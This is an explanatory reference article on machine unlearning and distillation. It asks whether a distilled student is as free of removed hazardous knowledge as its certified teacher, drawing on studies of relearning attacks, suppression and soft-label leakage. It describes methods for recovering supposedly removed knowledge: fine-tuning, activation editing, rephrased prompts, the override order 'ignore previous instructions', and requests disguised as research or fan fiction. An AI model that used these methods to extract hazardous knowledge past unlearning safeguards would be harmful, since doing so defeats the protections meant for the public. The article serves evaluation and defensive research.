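# Testing whether a distilled student model is as free of removed knowledge as its unlearned teacher

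## The claim to be tested and the models it compares

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses specified knowledge but keeps its other abilities. It developed in response to privacy law, as a way to honour requests to delete personal data. Researchers now also study it as a way to remove hazardous knowledge, such as techniques for cyberattacks, from large language models.

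Suppose a developer does this to a large model. An outside assessor tests the result and issues a knowledge-removal certificate, a document recording the finding that this checkpoint (one saved set of the model's weights) lacks the specified knowledge under stated tests. Because the large model is expensive to run, the developer trains a smaller model to imitate it and releases the smaller one. The certificate covers only the large model, which the public will never use, and nobody has tested the released model. The developer would like the finding to apply to the smaller model too, but someone must first show that the smaller model is at least as free of the specified knowledge as the large one.

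The certificate in this story is hypothetical, as no organisation appears to issue one for a language model as of early December 2026. Existing AI certificates cover how companies manage AI. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes two international standards: ISO/IEC 42001, from December 2023, which requires companies to assign responsibility for AI and assess its risks, and ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, which governs the private bodies that audit those management systems. A company could hold such a certificate regardless of what knowledge its models contain. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or by third parties that they license, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

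The technical basis is missing too. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey that runs to mid-2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude that the field cannot currently certify that any deployed unlearning has removed knowledge rather than concealed it. In 2026, Google Research presented a statistical test for auditing unlearning, but Nachez points out in *Machine unlearning* that its published validations use synthetic benchmarks and particle-physics data, not language models.

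"Certified unlearning" already has a separate, mathematical meaning, on which *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) builds. There it describes an unlearning algorithm whose results are statistically hard to tell from retraining without the deleted data. In the form that Shankar and colleagues give, for every set τ of possible models,

Pr(unlearned model ∈ τ) ≤ e^ε · Pr(retrained model ∈ τ) + δ

where small values of ε and δ mean a close match. This is a property of a procedure, whereas an assessor's finding concerns one file. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proposes a way to bridge the two, by checking the concrete model that a developer is about to release against a contract fixed beforehand. A distilled model is a further step away, because a different procedure produced it.

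### Suppression and removal

A model can score badly on a test of forgotten knowledge because the knowledge has been suppressed or because it has been removed. Suppressed knowledge is still in the weights, but something blocks its expression. After removal, the knowledge is gone and nothing left in the weights would speed its return. Shankar and colleagues place a level between these, where the internal traces are weaker but partial recovery is still possible. In their reading, none of the families of methods they reviewed achieves removal.

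Recent evidence suggests that suppression is the usual outcome. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public checkpoints that others had unlearned on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The figures here come from Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026). The scores of the 23 checkpoints fell towards chance on the benchmark's 1,987 questions. But when Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the texts of the possible answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most questions that the original model had got right. In models unlearned with the methods that had the best benchmark results, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than before unlearning. This extra activity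 added noise that disrupted the computation of the answer but left the knowledge in place. The study did not test whether any of these models could help someone carry out an attack.

Suppression can also be a design choice. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) presents a system that drafts each answer with the original model, compares the probabilities that the original and unlearned models assign to the draft, and rejects it if the gap is too large. On the paper's benchmarks, the system's forgetting scores converge to those of a model retrained without the data. But the system still contains the original model, and anyone who obtained the system's weights would have that model in full.

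### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) note in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that developers already use it widely to cut running costs. At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Ordinary training uses only the token that actually came next as the target. Distillation can instead use the teacher's whole probability distribution, and these targets are called soft labels.

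The loss that Lee and colleagues used is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write T(v) and S(v) for the probabilities that teacher and student give to token v after the same preceding text. Then at one position

KL(T ‖ S) = Σᵥ T(v) · log [ T(v) / S(v) ]

and training adjusts the student to make the average over all positions in the training texts as small as possible. Take a vocabulary of three tokens. If the teacher gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.085 (with natural logarithms). It reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same. "Forward" refers to the weighting by the teacher's probabilities, which makes the loss large wherever the teacher finds a token likely and the student gives it almost nothing.

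The formula contains only outputs, not weights, so a student with a fresh initialisation (random starting weights) cannot directly copy whatever the teacher's weights still hold. It can learn only what shows in the teacher's outputs on the training texts. But many students do not start with random weights. Lee and colleagues found that a student whose starting weights once held the knowledge can match a clean teacher's outputs almost perfectly and still relearn the knowledge fast. The loss also doesn't measure how closely the student matches the teacher on texts outside the training set. A distillation loss near zero is therefore weak evidence that the student is clean.

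### The four models

The test compares four models. The original model is the one before unlearning, with the knowledge intact. The teacher is the unlearned and certified model, and the student is distilled from the teacher. The never-taught reference is trained in the same way as the others but without the data to be forgotten. Lee and colleagues call the original the "reference model" and the never-taught model the "oracle".

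Researchers treat the never-taught reference as the gold standard because an attack can add new knowledge to a model as well as recover old knowledge. Suppose a tester fine-tunes an unlearned model on a little relevant text, and the model then answers half the questions correctly. Some of those answers may come from old knowledge and some from the text. Fine-tuning a never-taught model in the same way shows how much a model can learn from the text alone, and only the part of the unlearned model's score above that level is a sign of leftover knowledge.

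The meaning of "without the data" depends on the purpose of unlearning. In privacy cases, the deleted records are a definite part of the training set, and the reference is a model trained on the rest. For hazardous capabilities, as Lee and colleagues explain, the forget set (examples of the knowledge to be removed) and the retain set (examples of what should stay) are curated samples that need not match any part of the training data. The reference is then a model trained on the original data after everything directly related to the capability has been perfectly filtered out. Someone has to decide what is directly related, and different decisions would produce different reference models.

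This is manageable in small experiments. Lee and colleagues trained an original model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference of the same design on the English alone. Korean is easy to separate from English, but hazardous biology is much harder to separate from the rest of a web-scale corpus. Filtering also requires labels for all of the pretraining data, which Lee and colleagues consider often infeasible, and the second training run adds further expense. Tiwary and colleagues use a retrained model for evaluation only and call it impractical for actual use. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) reports that researchers without a retrained model fall back on proxies such as accuracy, or on attacks that try to infer whether a given record was in the training data.

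Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, regard training separate models with different capabilities as a gold standard but prohibitively expensive. They propose instead to train one model with removable modules for dual-use knowledge. Anthropic, which took part in the research, calls the results preliminary and has not applied the method to any production model. With distillation, a smaller student may learn more slowly than a large model simply because of its size, so a fair comparison needs a reference model of the student's size rather than one built for the teacher.

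### What "at least as clean" means

Let A be a named class of attacks and B a set of budgets, measured for example in prompts or fine-tuning steps. For a model M, let E(M, a, b) be the highest score on the forgotten knowledge that attack a obtains within budget b. The student S is at least as clean as the teacher T, up to a margin m, if

E(S, a, b) ≤ E(T, a, b) + m  for every a in A and every b in B.

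The developer and assessor fix m before testing, and its permissible size depends on both statistics and policy. An attack here means a procedure, including any search for good settings, that the tester runs afresh on each model. Reusing a prompt tuned against the teacher would understate how much knowledge can be extracted from the student. The score must also rise with knowledge, so if the measure is a prediction error, which falls as a model learns, the tester has to reverse its sign.

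This is a pointwise claim, since it must hold attack by attack. A weaker claim compares only each model's worst case:

maxₐ E(S, a, b) ≤ maxₐ E(T, a, b) + m.

The pointwise claim implies the weaker one, because the attack that works best on the student scores at most m higher on it than on the teacher, and its score on the teacher cannot exceed the teacher's maximum. The converse does not hold. Suppose rephrased questions recover 30% of the answers from the teacher and 55% from the student, while fine-tuning recovers 60% from the teacher and 58% from the student. The student passes the worst-case comparison, 58% against 60%. But a user who can only type questions recovers 25 percentage points more of the answers from the student than from the certified teacher, and such users matter most for a cheap model meant for wide release.

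Lee and colleagues' main measure was the maximum over attacks at several learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each fine-tuning update). In their experiment on matching a never-taught model's outputs, they also checked that the pattern held at each learning rate separately. Both forms of the claim are therefore practical to test, but neither covers attacks outside A.

### Relative and absolute claims

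The inequality above is a relative claim that the student is no worse than its teacher. Replacing T with a never-taught reference N of the student's size turns it into an absolute claim that the student is no worse than a model that never had the knowledge.

A strong teacher links the two. If, on the same attacks and budgets, the teacher scores at most k above N and the student at most m above the teacher, the student scores at most k + m above N. If the developer later distils the student, that step adds its own margin to this limit.

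If the teacher only suppresses its knowledge, k is large and the relative claim is worth very little. Shankar and colleagues report that Łucki and colleagues attacked an unlearned model by editing its internal signals, which raised its accuracy on the biology part of WMDP to 64.7%, against 64.4% for the model before unlearning. If that unlearned model were the teacher, a student could score 64% under the same attack and pass. The original model's unattacked score would also pass. The comparison would still rule out some students under weaker attacks, such as plain prompting, but a certificate matters for the attacks that defeat the teacher.

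A test of the relative claim can also fail a student that should pass, if the score is badly chosen. *Compared to What?* (2026) measured the log-probability that models gave to true facts about people, such as their city of residence. A version of the small language model GPT-2 that had never learned the facts averaged −9.0 nats (units of natural logarithm), or a probability of roughly one in 8,000. Two versions in which the facts had been deliberately suppressed averaged −46 and −28, far lower than ignorance would produce. Compared with a teacher at −46, a student at −12 would appear to retain much more of the removed knowledge, although its score is far closer to that of the model that never learned the facts.

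Lee and colleagues use a scale that holds both claims at once. With P for performance on the forgotten knowledge after a relearning attack, they compute

robustness = (P of student − P of teacher) / (P of never-taught − P of teacher).

A ratio of zero means the student is as easy to attack as its teacher, and one means it resists as well as the never-taught reference model. If the teacher relearns to 60%, the reference to 20% and the student to 30%, the student scores 0.75. It easily passes the relative test but fails the absolute one unless the margin is at least 10 points. The ratio becomes unstable when the teacher is close to the reference, because its denominator is then close to zero.

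### What access each test needs

A tester with prompt access only can send questions and read answers. According to Shankar and colleagues, most published evaluations of unlearning assume this level of access. Prompting can still find more than standard benchmarks do. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a study in which researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts on models that had seemed to forget. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), they recovered the knowledge in up to 84.3% of tests, but that is the maximum, and typical rates may be much lower.

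With access to output probabilities, the tester can measure the probability the model assigns to a given answer, even one it never prints. The answer-ranking test of Shone and Dunlap uses these probabilities, as does the comparison in *Compared to What?*, which flagged every unlearned model in the study, including some that had passed tests of their internal states. That comparison also requires a matched never-taught model, which is harder to obtain than the probabilities.

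Relearning attacks require fine-tuning the model. A tester who has the weights can do this directly, but seeing the weights is not necessary, because the developer can instead provide a service that fine-tunes the model on data the tester supplies.

With full access to the weights, a tester can run all the remaining tests, which include reading internal activations, deleting parts of the network and editing its signals. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) argues that behavioural tests give the weakest guarantee and that higher assurance requires examining the internal mechanism. But some of these tests have no counterpart on the student. In some of the checkpoints that Shone and Dunlap studied, restoring a small group of altered neurons to their original state recovered the lost answers. A student of a different size, trained from random weights, has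 no original state to restore. A pointwise comparison cannot include an attack that a tester can run on only one of the two models.

The test should allow at least as much access as attackers will have after release. Suppose the teacher was available only through the developer's own interface and was certified using prompting tests, and the developer then publishes the student's weights. Even a favourable comparison on prompts would not cover fine-tuning, which anyone who downloads the student can do.

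## Experiments that distilled an unlearned model and attacked both

Lee and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) provide the most direct evidence on whether a student is as free of removed knowledge as its teacher. They distilled unlearned models into students, then fine-tuned both teachers and students on the removed material. The students recovered it more slowly. The experiments varied considerably in scale and in the students' starting weights, and the benefit of distillation ranged from slight to large.

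### Same outputs, different starting weights

In the first experiment, Lee and colleagues used a teacher that had never been taught the knowledge, rather than one that had unlearned it. Unlearning methods usually train a model to change its outputs, and the best outputs they can aim for are those of a model that never had the knowledge. To test what a method would achieve if it reached those outputs, they trained two students to imitate the never-taught teacher. One student started as the original model, with the knowledge in its weights, and the other started from random weights. The paper calls this procedure oracle matching.

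They ran it in two settings, with small models built to the design of Google's Gemma 2.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
| Knowledge to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Knowledge to forget | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Training of the original model | About 2 billion tokens | About 100 million tokens |
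| Measure | Prediction loss on held-out text | Accuracy on held-out problems |
| Relearning attack | 500 steps, about 8 million tokens | 500 steps, about 2 million tokens |

Both students trained on the original model's full mixture of texts, including the Korean and the multiplication problems that were to be forgotten. But their targets on this material were the predictions of a model that had never learned it. In both settings, each student's KL divergence from the teacher fell close to zero.

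Lee and colleagues then attacked the two students and the teacher at ten learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.001. They measured each model every five steps and highlighted the best result from any learning rate at that step, which is what an attacker who always knew the best rate would get. The student that began as the original model quickly regained Korean and multiplication, while the student that began from random weights relearned them about as slowly as the teacher, which had never been taught them.

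The two students differed only in their starting weights, so the gap in relearning speed must come from something in those weights that was not visible in the outputs. An assessor would therefore need to know how a student was initialized before distillation.

A model that relearns removed knowledge slowly can still relearn it. One of the paper's authors later pointed out that even the arithmetic model that was never taught the removed skill reached about 50% accuracy under the full attack, which itself teaches multiplication.

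*RULER* (2026) adds independent evidence of the gap between outputs and weights from its tests of Bad Teacher, an unlearning method that trains a student to match a randomly initialised teacher on the records to be forgotten. The models passed output tests at all three forget-set sizes, but a measure of their internal representations still detected significant traces of the records.

### Students of unlearned teachers

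A developer with a never-taught model would have no need to unlearn anything. The second experiment, Unlearn-and-Distill, therefore replaced the ideal teacher with models that ordinary unlearning methods had produced. Lee and colleagues chose three methods that work in different ways:

- Gradient Difference (GradDiff) trains the model to predict the retain set better and the forget set worse. It minimises the loss on the first minus the loss on the second.
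- Maximizing Entropy (MaxEnt) pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely, and trains normally on the retain set.
- Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on internal activations. At chosen layers it pushes the activations on forget-set text towards a random direction, and it holds those on retain-set text close to the original model's.

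The unlearning methods produced quite different teachers. The original language model had an average loss of 3.5 nats per token on Korean. MaxEnt raised this to 12.4, almost exactly the loss of a uniform guess over Gemma's vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens (the natural logarithm of 256,000 is about 12.45). GradDiff raised it above 30 at every learning rate tried, so its models did far worse on Korean than uniform guessing. Neither method harmed English much. RMU harmed it more, and even its gentlest setting raised the English loss from 4.9 to 5.5, while raising the Korean loss only to 7.3.

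The experiments then distilled each teacher into a randomly initialized student with the same architecture. Each student trained on the same data as the original model for as many update steps, so distillation took about as much compute as a new pretraining run. The method did reduce labelling, since unlearning used labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data and the distillation texts needed no labels.

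The student relearned more slowly than its teacher in all six pairings of method and setting, both at the worst-case learning rate and on average over learning rates. In some pairings, the student's curve came close to the never-taught model's. The teachers' distorted predictions cannot explain the difference, because a student that imitates its teacher well starts the attack with similar distortions. The GradDiff teacher lost these distortions quickly, unlike its student.

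Distillation worked less well for RMU on arithmetic. The student was clearly harder to attack than its teacher but much less resistant than the never-taught model. The RMU teacher kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, whereas the MaxEnt teacher scored 80% and 1.3%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the success of distillation depends on how well the teacher separates what it keeps from what it forgets. That is plausible, since a teacher that still solves some multiplications gives the student some correct targets to learn from. But the RMU teacher was also unlearned with a different kind of method, and a single case cannot show whether the method, the lower retained accuracy or the incomplete forgetting mattered.

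All of these teachers had suppressed the knowledge and relearned it fast, so a competent assessor with fine-tuning access would have refused to certify them. A student has a lot of room to improve on such a teacher. The closer parallel to a teacher that deserves its certificate is the random-weight student's teacher in the oracle-matching experiment. That student did about as well as its teacher, which is all the certificate would require, but its teacher had never contained the knowledge. No experiment has yet paired a random-weight student with an unlearned teacher that itself resists relearning.

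### Starting from a damaged copy

Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues looked for something cheaper. In UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), the student starts as a damaged copy of its own teacher and distillation repairs it. If θ stands for the teacher's weights and N for a set of random weights, the student's starting weights are

(1 − α) · θ + α · β · N

The mixing coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the teacher is lost, and β sets the strength of the noise. The paper's main comparison of methods uses α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, so each of the student's weights is 40% of the teacher's value plus 6% of a random one. With both at 1, the student is completely random, as in Unlearn-and-Distill. With β = 0, the weights are only shrunk.

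Distillation stopped once the student had regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained material, or after one pass through the pretraining data. The experiments used MaxEnt teachers, five random seeds and eleven values of α from 0.1 to 0.8. A higher α damaged the student more, which made it harder to attack but slower to repair. In the language setting, robustness rose roughly in line with the compute used, and even α = 0.2 visibly improved it. In arithmetic, worthwhile gains appeared only from about α = 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the robustness of the never-taught model with 60–80% of the compute needed to train one. Changing β made much less difference.

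An amount of damage that helped with Korean did little for multiplication, and the paper gives no way to predict the right amount for a new kind of knowledge. An assessor therefore can't infer much from the procedure alone about whether a particular student is free of the removed knowledge, so certifying the procedure is a poor substitute for testing the student.

Lee and colleagues also compared UNDO with methods other researchers had designed to withstand fine-tuning. One was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights that can be changed slightly with little effect on the model's outputs. Another was RepNoise, which adds noise to the model's internal representations of the forgotten material. Both deteriorated significantly under stronger attacks. UNDO held up better after both 40 and 500 attack steps and came close to the never-taught model.

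### The test on hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues used Korean and multiplication as stand-ins for knowledge that someone might want to remove. They also tested their method on such knowledge, using the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP and Gemma-2-2B, a public model about twenty times the size of their English–Korean one. They unlearned each subject with MaxEnt or RMU and then applied UNDO with α = 0.25 and β = 0.

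These values make the intervention mild. The student started with all its teacher's weights multiplied by 0.75, which leaves their relative values unchanged. This is far from a fresh initialisation, so the experiment tested partial repair. The paper includes no test of hazardous knowledge with a student that started from random weights.

The Gemma-2-2B experiment used too little distillation data to repair heavier damage. The model had been trained on 2 trillion tokens, and distillation used 300 million, or 0.015% of that. In the small experiments, repairing a student after damage of α = 0.6 had taken about 35% of the pretraining corpus for language and 20% for arithmetic. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, the original model scored 0.55. After distillation, a student with α = 0.25 scored 0.49 and one with α = 0.35 scored 0.37. A student with α = 0.6, which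 had worked well in the small models, scored 0.25, the same as guessing.

The attacks were more varied than before. The paper describes seven kinds, which differed in the mix of texts, the question format and the length of the passages, and the researchers tried each at several learning rates. Some attacks shrank the model's weights slightly before fine-tuning it, and RepNoise was much more vulnerable to these than to the others. The researchers always included the UNDO student among their targets when searching for effective attacks, and they reported the most effective attack for each model. This makes the student less likely to appear free of the removed knowledge merely because the attacks were tuned on other models.

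On both subjects and with both unlearning methods, the student relearned more slowly than its teacher. But UNDO lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and once Lee and colleagues accounted for this loss, most of its advantage over rival methods disappeared. On biology, no method was better on both general ability and resistance to relearning, and on cybersecurity, UNDO was only competitive. They attribute this to undertraining and expect that a developer with the full corpus and enough compute would do better. The MMLU scores at different values of α make this plausible, but nobody has yet shown it.

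The student's lower general ability also complicates the comparison with its teacher, because answering WMDP questions takes reading and reasoning as well as hazardous facts. A student only partly repaired by distillation may score lower after an attack because it is a weaker model overall. Attacking a student repaired to its teacher's MMLU score would resolve this, but the 300-million-token budget was too small to produce one.

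### Lee's later reading of the results

In a personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee treats oracle matching as the core finding and draws a pessimistic lesson from it. Training produces weights that are useful for prediction, and the same weights support many abilities rather than storing each in a separate place. To remove one ability, a developer has to rebuild that shared structure, which takes more work the more of it must change. Lee suspects that no method will ever make a trained model forget robustly with little work.

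Lee also cautions that enough damage seems to be necessary for robust unlearning but does not guarantee it. The amount needed probably depends on the model's size, how long it was trained and the ability being removed. On Lee's account, someone still has to test whether the knowledge comes back when the distilled student is attacked.

Lee's explanation of why fresh students lack the removed knowledge is less certain. Lee speculates that a fresh student learns to cover the range of behaviour its teacher displays, and that a hidden capability may lie outside that range. Lee also draws on research into subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait of its teacher, such as a favourite animal, from data that never mentions it. According to the essay, this happens only when teacher and student start from the same weights.

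Later work has weakened that premise. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found such transfer between models with different starting weights, different training data and even different architectures, though it was usually much weaker. They tested Pythia, a family of small open models, and examined the students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control. The median rise in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model, and 0.8 points when both the starting weights and the order of the data differed. The largest rise in the second group, however, was 61.1 points. The result does not contradict what Lee and colleagues measured, because all of these students were pretrained models rather than blank networks, and a preference for an animal is very different from knowledge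 of pathogens. But it does show that different starting weights do not guarantee that nothing hidden is transferred.

### The dispute with Fabien Roger

Fabien Roger, who had investigated with Aghyad Deeb whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights, raised two objections in the online discussion of the paper. He asked whether unlearning followed by distillation amounts to data filtering, and he thought UNDO requires too much compute for what it achieves.

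The first objection starts from Roger's understanding that an RMU model produces noise when it detects harmful-looking text and otherwise behaves like the original model. A student distilled from it learns nothing useful from the texts its teacher flags and learns from the original model's predictions on the rest. A developer could get the same effect by training a classifier on a small labelled sample, then either skipping the texts it flags or using noise as the targets for them.

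Addie Foote, one of the paper's authors, replied that a student learns from its teacher's predictions, not from the data, and that predictions on harmless text can reveal knowledge. Suppose a company has data centres in two towns, and the model should forget the location of one. A filter removes every sentence about that data centre but keeps a sentence about the other. Where that sentence names the town, a teacher that knows both locations will give a high probability to both towns' names, so the student learns both. Unlearning changes the predictions themselves, so it can prevent leaks that filtering the text does not. The authors had seen such leakage in a preliminary experiment on simple children's stories, though filtering before distillation had worked for English and Korean.

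Roger accepted the distinction but doubted that it helps in the case of RMU. He argued that if the RMU model fails to flag the sentence about the second data centre, it will behave as the original does there and leak in the same way. He was about 60% confident in this and asked whether the authors had checked, which they had not. Foote guessed that small differences on harmless text matter a good deal, and mentioned that RMU had produced the less robust student in arithmetic.

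Another author defended the method on practical grounds. To filter data, a developer must know in advance which texts produce a capability, and dangerous capabilities may come from combinations of harmless facts. Unlearning starts from behaviour already observed, and the developer can repeat it until the teacher behaves well before distilling it. It also needs far fewer labels than filtering. Roger replied that his classifier would need few labels too. On repetition, he argued that shallow unlearning makes it hard to know whether the teacher produces noise on the pretraining texts that matter.

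Roger seems to be right about labels, because the 0.01% figure counts only the examples used for unlearning, and a classifier could train on a sample of that size. An experiment could test how closely an RMU teacher resembles a classifier by distilling one student from an RMU teacher and another from the original model with flagged passages masked, and then attacking both. The result matters for certification. If Roger's view is correct, how free the student is of the removed knowledge depends on what the teacher does with borderline passages in the distillation corpus, which a benchmark score for the teacher does not measure.

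Roger's second objection was that UNDO uses too much compute. He had hoped for a method that came close to perfect robustness with 1% of the pretraining compute. By his reading of the results, UNDO needs about 30% of the compute of training from scratch to get halfway from the teacher to the never-taught model. He doubted that anyone would want to use it, since spending half the compute of full retraining brings fewer benefits and adds some risk to an expensive run.

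The authors replied that their attack was extremely strong and that the percentages are more useful for comparing noise levels than for forecasting how much compute a company would need. Another participant was surprised that full distillation had taken as much compute as pretraining. Foote's side guessed that this was because they had not adjusted the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the teacher's probabilities, and because their original models had trained only briefly, which made pretraining's compute look small. Roger came to see that a low-compute UNDO run could be useful as a rehearsal before a full distillation.

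The cost objection is much weaker for a developer who already plans to distil a smaller model, because the unlearning step is the only extra expense. The paper makes this argument too. But the saving depends on the developer's usual distillation method not passing the old knowledge to the student, and commercial developers may use shortcuts that the experiments did not cover, such as starting the student from parts of an existing model.

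### Students that start from the original weights

Much of the research that combines distillation with unlearning trains the original model, rather than a fresh student, to adopt a new behaviour. *Divergence Decoding* (2026), for example, steers a model at run time with two auxiliary models. It then trains the original model to imitate the steered system on the forget set, which avoids running three models at once. By the logic of oracle matching, this student may still hold the removed knowledge however well it imitates the steered system.

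*DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) used a similar method with a simpler teacher. The teacher is the original model with an instruction before each question to answer as if it had never known the Harry Potter books. The student is the same model without the instruction, trained to reproduce the teacher's scores for the top 1,000 tokens at the first position of the answer. The main test used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and scored the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0 to 100.

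On 500 plain questions about the books, the teacher scored 4.52 and the student 5.98, against 39.99 for the original. When the questioner added an order to ignore previous instructions, the teacher's score rose to 37.62 and the student's only to 7.27. The student was slightly worse than its teacher on plain questions but far better when the order was added, so the two have to be compared attack by attack. More elaborate prompts that disguised the request as research or fan fiction still extracted the information from the student about 36% of the time. Zhong and colleagues did not try relearning attacks, to which a student with the original weights would be most vulnerable.

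The researchers also tested a bad teacher, unlearned by gradient ascent. This older method trains the model to do worse on the forget set, and without a safeguard it can wreck the model's general abilities. Models unlearned this way scored 0.00 on the official set of 100 Harry Potter questions, but a student distilled from one scored 17.40, compared with 4.27 for the student of the prompted teacher. On unrelated questions, it scored 42.86, compared with 78.33 for the prompted teacher's student. When a student imitated the collapsed teacher only on the forget set, it kept its general knowledge, scoring 77.82 on unrelated questions, but it forgot no better, scoring 18.04 on the Harry Potter questions.

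A student can therefore show much more of the removed knowledge than its teacher, even on plain questions that the teacher fails completely. The student's weights held this knowledge from the start, and the teacher's broken outputs were too poor a signal to suppress it. A randomly initialized student would have had no such knowledge to suppress, so the result does not carry over directly to fresh students. Together with the RMU case in arithmetic, though, it suggests that assessors should check how much general ability the teacher has kept, because a teacher that forgot everything scores very well on the forget set but may still be a poor one to distill from.

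One recent result seems to go against the rule that contaminated weights relearn fast. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, also distil into the model that holds the knowledge, and they report that it stays close to a never-taught model even under relearning attacks. Their method moves a copy of the model part of the way back to the weights it had before it learned the material, retrains the copy briefly on the retain set, and reads off how its predictions have changed. The model then learns to imitate an exaggerated version of that change. If θ is the current model, θ₀ its earlier weights and ρ the fraction of the way back, the copy starts at

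(1 − ρ) · θ + ρ · θ₀

This is the UNDO formula with the earlier weights in place of random noise. In the tests, the model learned the knowledge by fine-tuning on facts about invented authors, so a clean earlier version existed. For knowledge acquired throughout pretraining, the only earlier version certain to be clean is the random network that training started from, and using it removes the method's main advantage. The result is good evidence that the method can remove a small amount of recently learned knowledge, but much weaker evidence that it can remove biology that a model learned over trillions of tokens.

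### What remains untested

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated Unlearn-and-Distill at the original scale or a larger one. The nearest larger test did not include distilled students. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) attacked public models made from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ten different unlearning or tamper-resistance methods. It fine-tuned them on 1,020 questions from the biology part of WMDP and tested them on 255 others. None of the methods prevented relearning once the search over learning rates was wide enough. A distilled student might have failed too, since even Lee and colleagues' never-taught model learned half of its multiplication problems under attack. A test would have to compare relearning speeds to show a benefit from distillation at this scale.

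The design of Lee and colleagues is good within its limits. They attack the teacher and student in the same way, search for the best settings, and compare both with a model that was never taught the knowledge. Their results support the claim that, for models of 100 to 300 million parameters and knowledge that is easy to distinguish from the rest, a student with fresh weights and the same architecture relearns more slowly than a teacher that only suppresses its knowledge.

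The case that opened this reference differs from those experiments in several ways. The developer's student is smaller than its teacher, whereas the paper's students were always the same size as theirs. Hazardous biology is also harder to separate from harmless text than Korean is from English, so a teacher's predictions on harmless text can reveal more of the removed knowledge. The paper's attacks all used fine-tuning, and its authors acknowledge that other kinds of attack might work on the students. They also attacked the students straight after distillation, but developers often train a distilled model further to follow instructions, and any of that later data could bring back some of what the teacher had lost.

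To close most of these gaps, an experiment would need to distil an unlearned teacher of several billion parameters that had survived relearning attacks into a smaller, randomly initialised network. It would also need to compare the student with a model of the same size that was never taught the removed knowledge. The student would need enough distillation data to regain its general abilities, and the 300 million tokens used in the Gemma test were too few for that.

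## How a student can acquire what its teacher no longer shows

All of a student's knowledge comes from its starting weights, its training texts and its training targets. Any of these can carry knowledge that the teacher seems to have lost. An assessor might check the teacher's answers to a few thousand questions, while distillation can train the student on the teacher's predictions for hundreds of millions of tokens. Those predictions may include a fact that the questions didn't cover.

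### Facts in the teacher's probabilities

A soft label records the probability the teacher assigns to each possible answer, so it can reveal more than the answer to the question at hand. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) measured how much more by making a teacher memorise a list of items with random labels, training a student on the teacher's soft labels for part of the list, and testing the student on the rest. Because the labels were random, no rule linked the items, so the student could beat guessing on the held-out part only by drawing on what the teacher had memorised.

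In the test closest to a modern language model, the teacher was a version of GPT-2 that had memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each assigned to one of 1,000 classes. Students of the same design were trained on the teacher's soft labels for 20%, 50% or 80% of the sequences. They classified 21.3%, 52.4% and 65.2% of the remaining sequences correctly, respectively, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

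A simple linear model shows how this is possible. Suppose the teacher has d weights and sorts items into two classes by computing a score, the weighted sum of an item's d features. The soft label reveals that score, so each example gives the student one linear equation in the d unknown weights. If the teacher memorised n items and the student sees a fraction ρ of them, the student can solve for every weight once

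ρ · n ≥ d

The student then agrees with the teacher on all inputs, including the ones the student never saw. A teacher of this kind can memorise up to about 2d random items, so for some list lengths the teacher holds the whole list and the student can recover the missing part. With d = 1,600 and ρ = 0.8, Behrens and Zdeborová found that the student got at least 99% of the missing fifth right once the list had about 2,000 items.

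The effect depends heavily on temperature, the number by which the developer divides the teacher's scores before turning them into probabilities. A high temperature makes the small differences among unlikely answers easier to learn from. Behrens and Zdeborová also tested a small transformer that had memorised 30% of all sums modulo 113. At temperature 10, a student with enough soft labels correctly answered every held-out sum that the teacher had memorised, but did as badly as the teacher on the sums it had not memorised. At temperature 0.1, the soft labels were almost the same as plain answers, and it no longer mattered which teacher the student had learned from.

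In one of their checks, which used a network with 100 classes, they deleted every example of one class from the student's training data, and the student still classified that class well. When they instead deleted that class's entry from the soft labels of all the other examples, accuracy on the class fell sharply. Removing the forget set from the distillation corpus resembles the first deletion, so it may achieve little if the teacher's predictions on the remaining texts still contain the knowledge.

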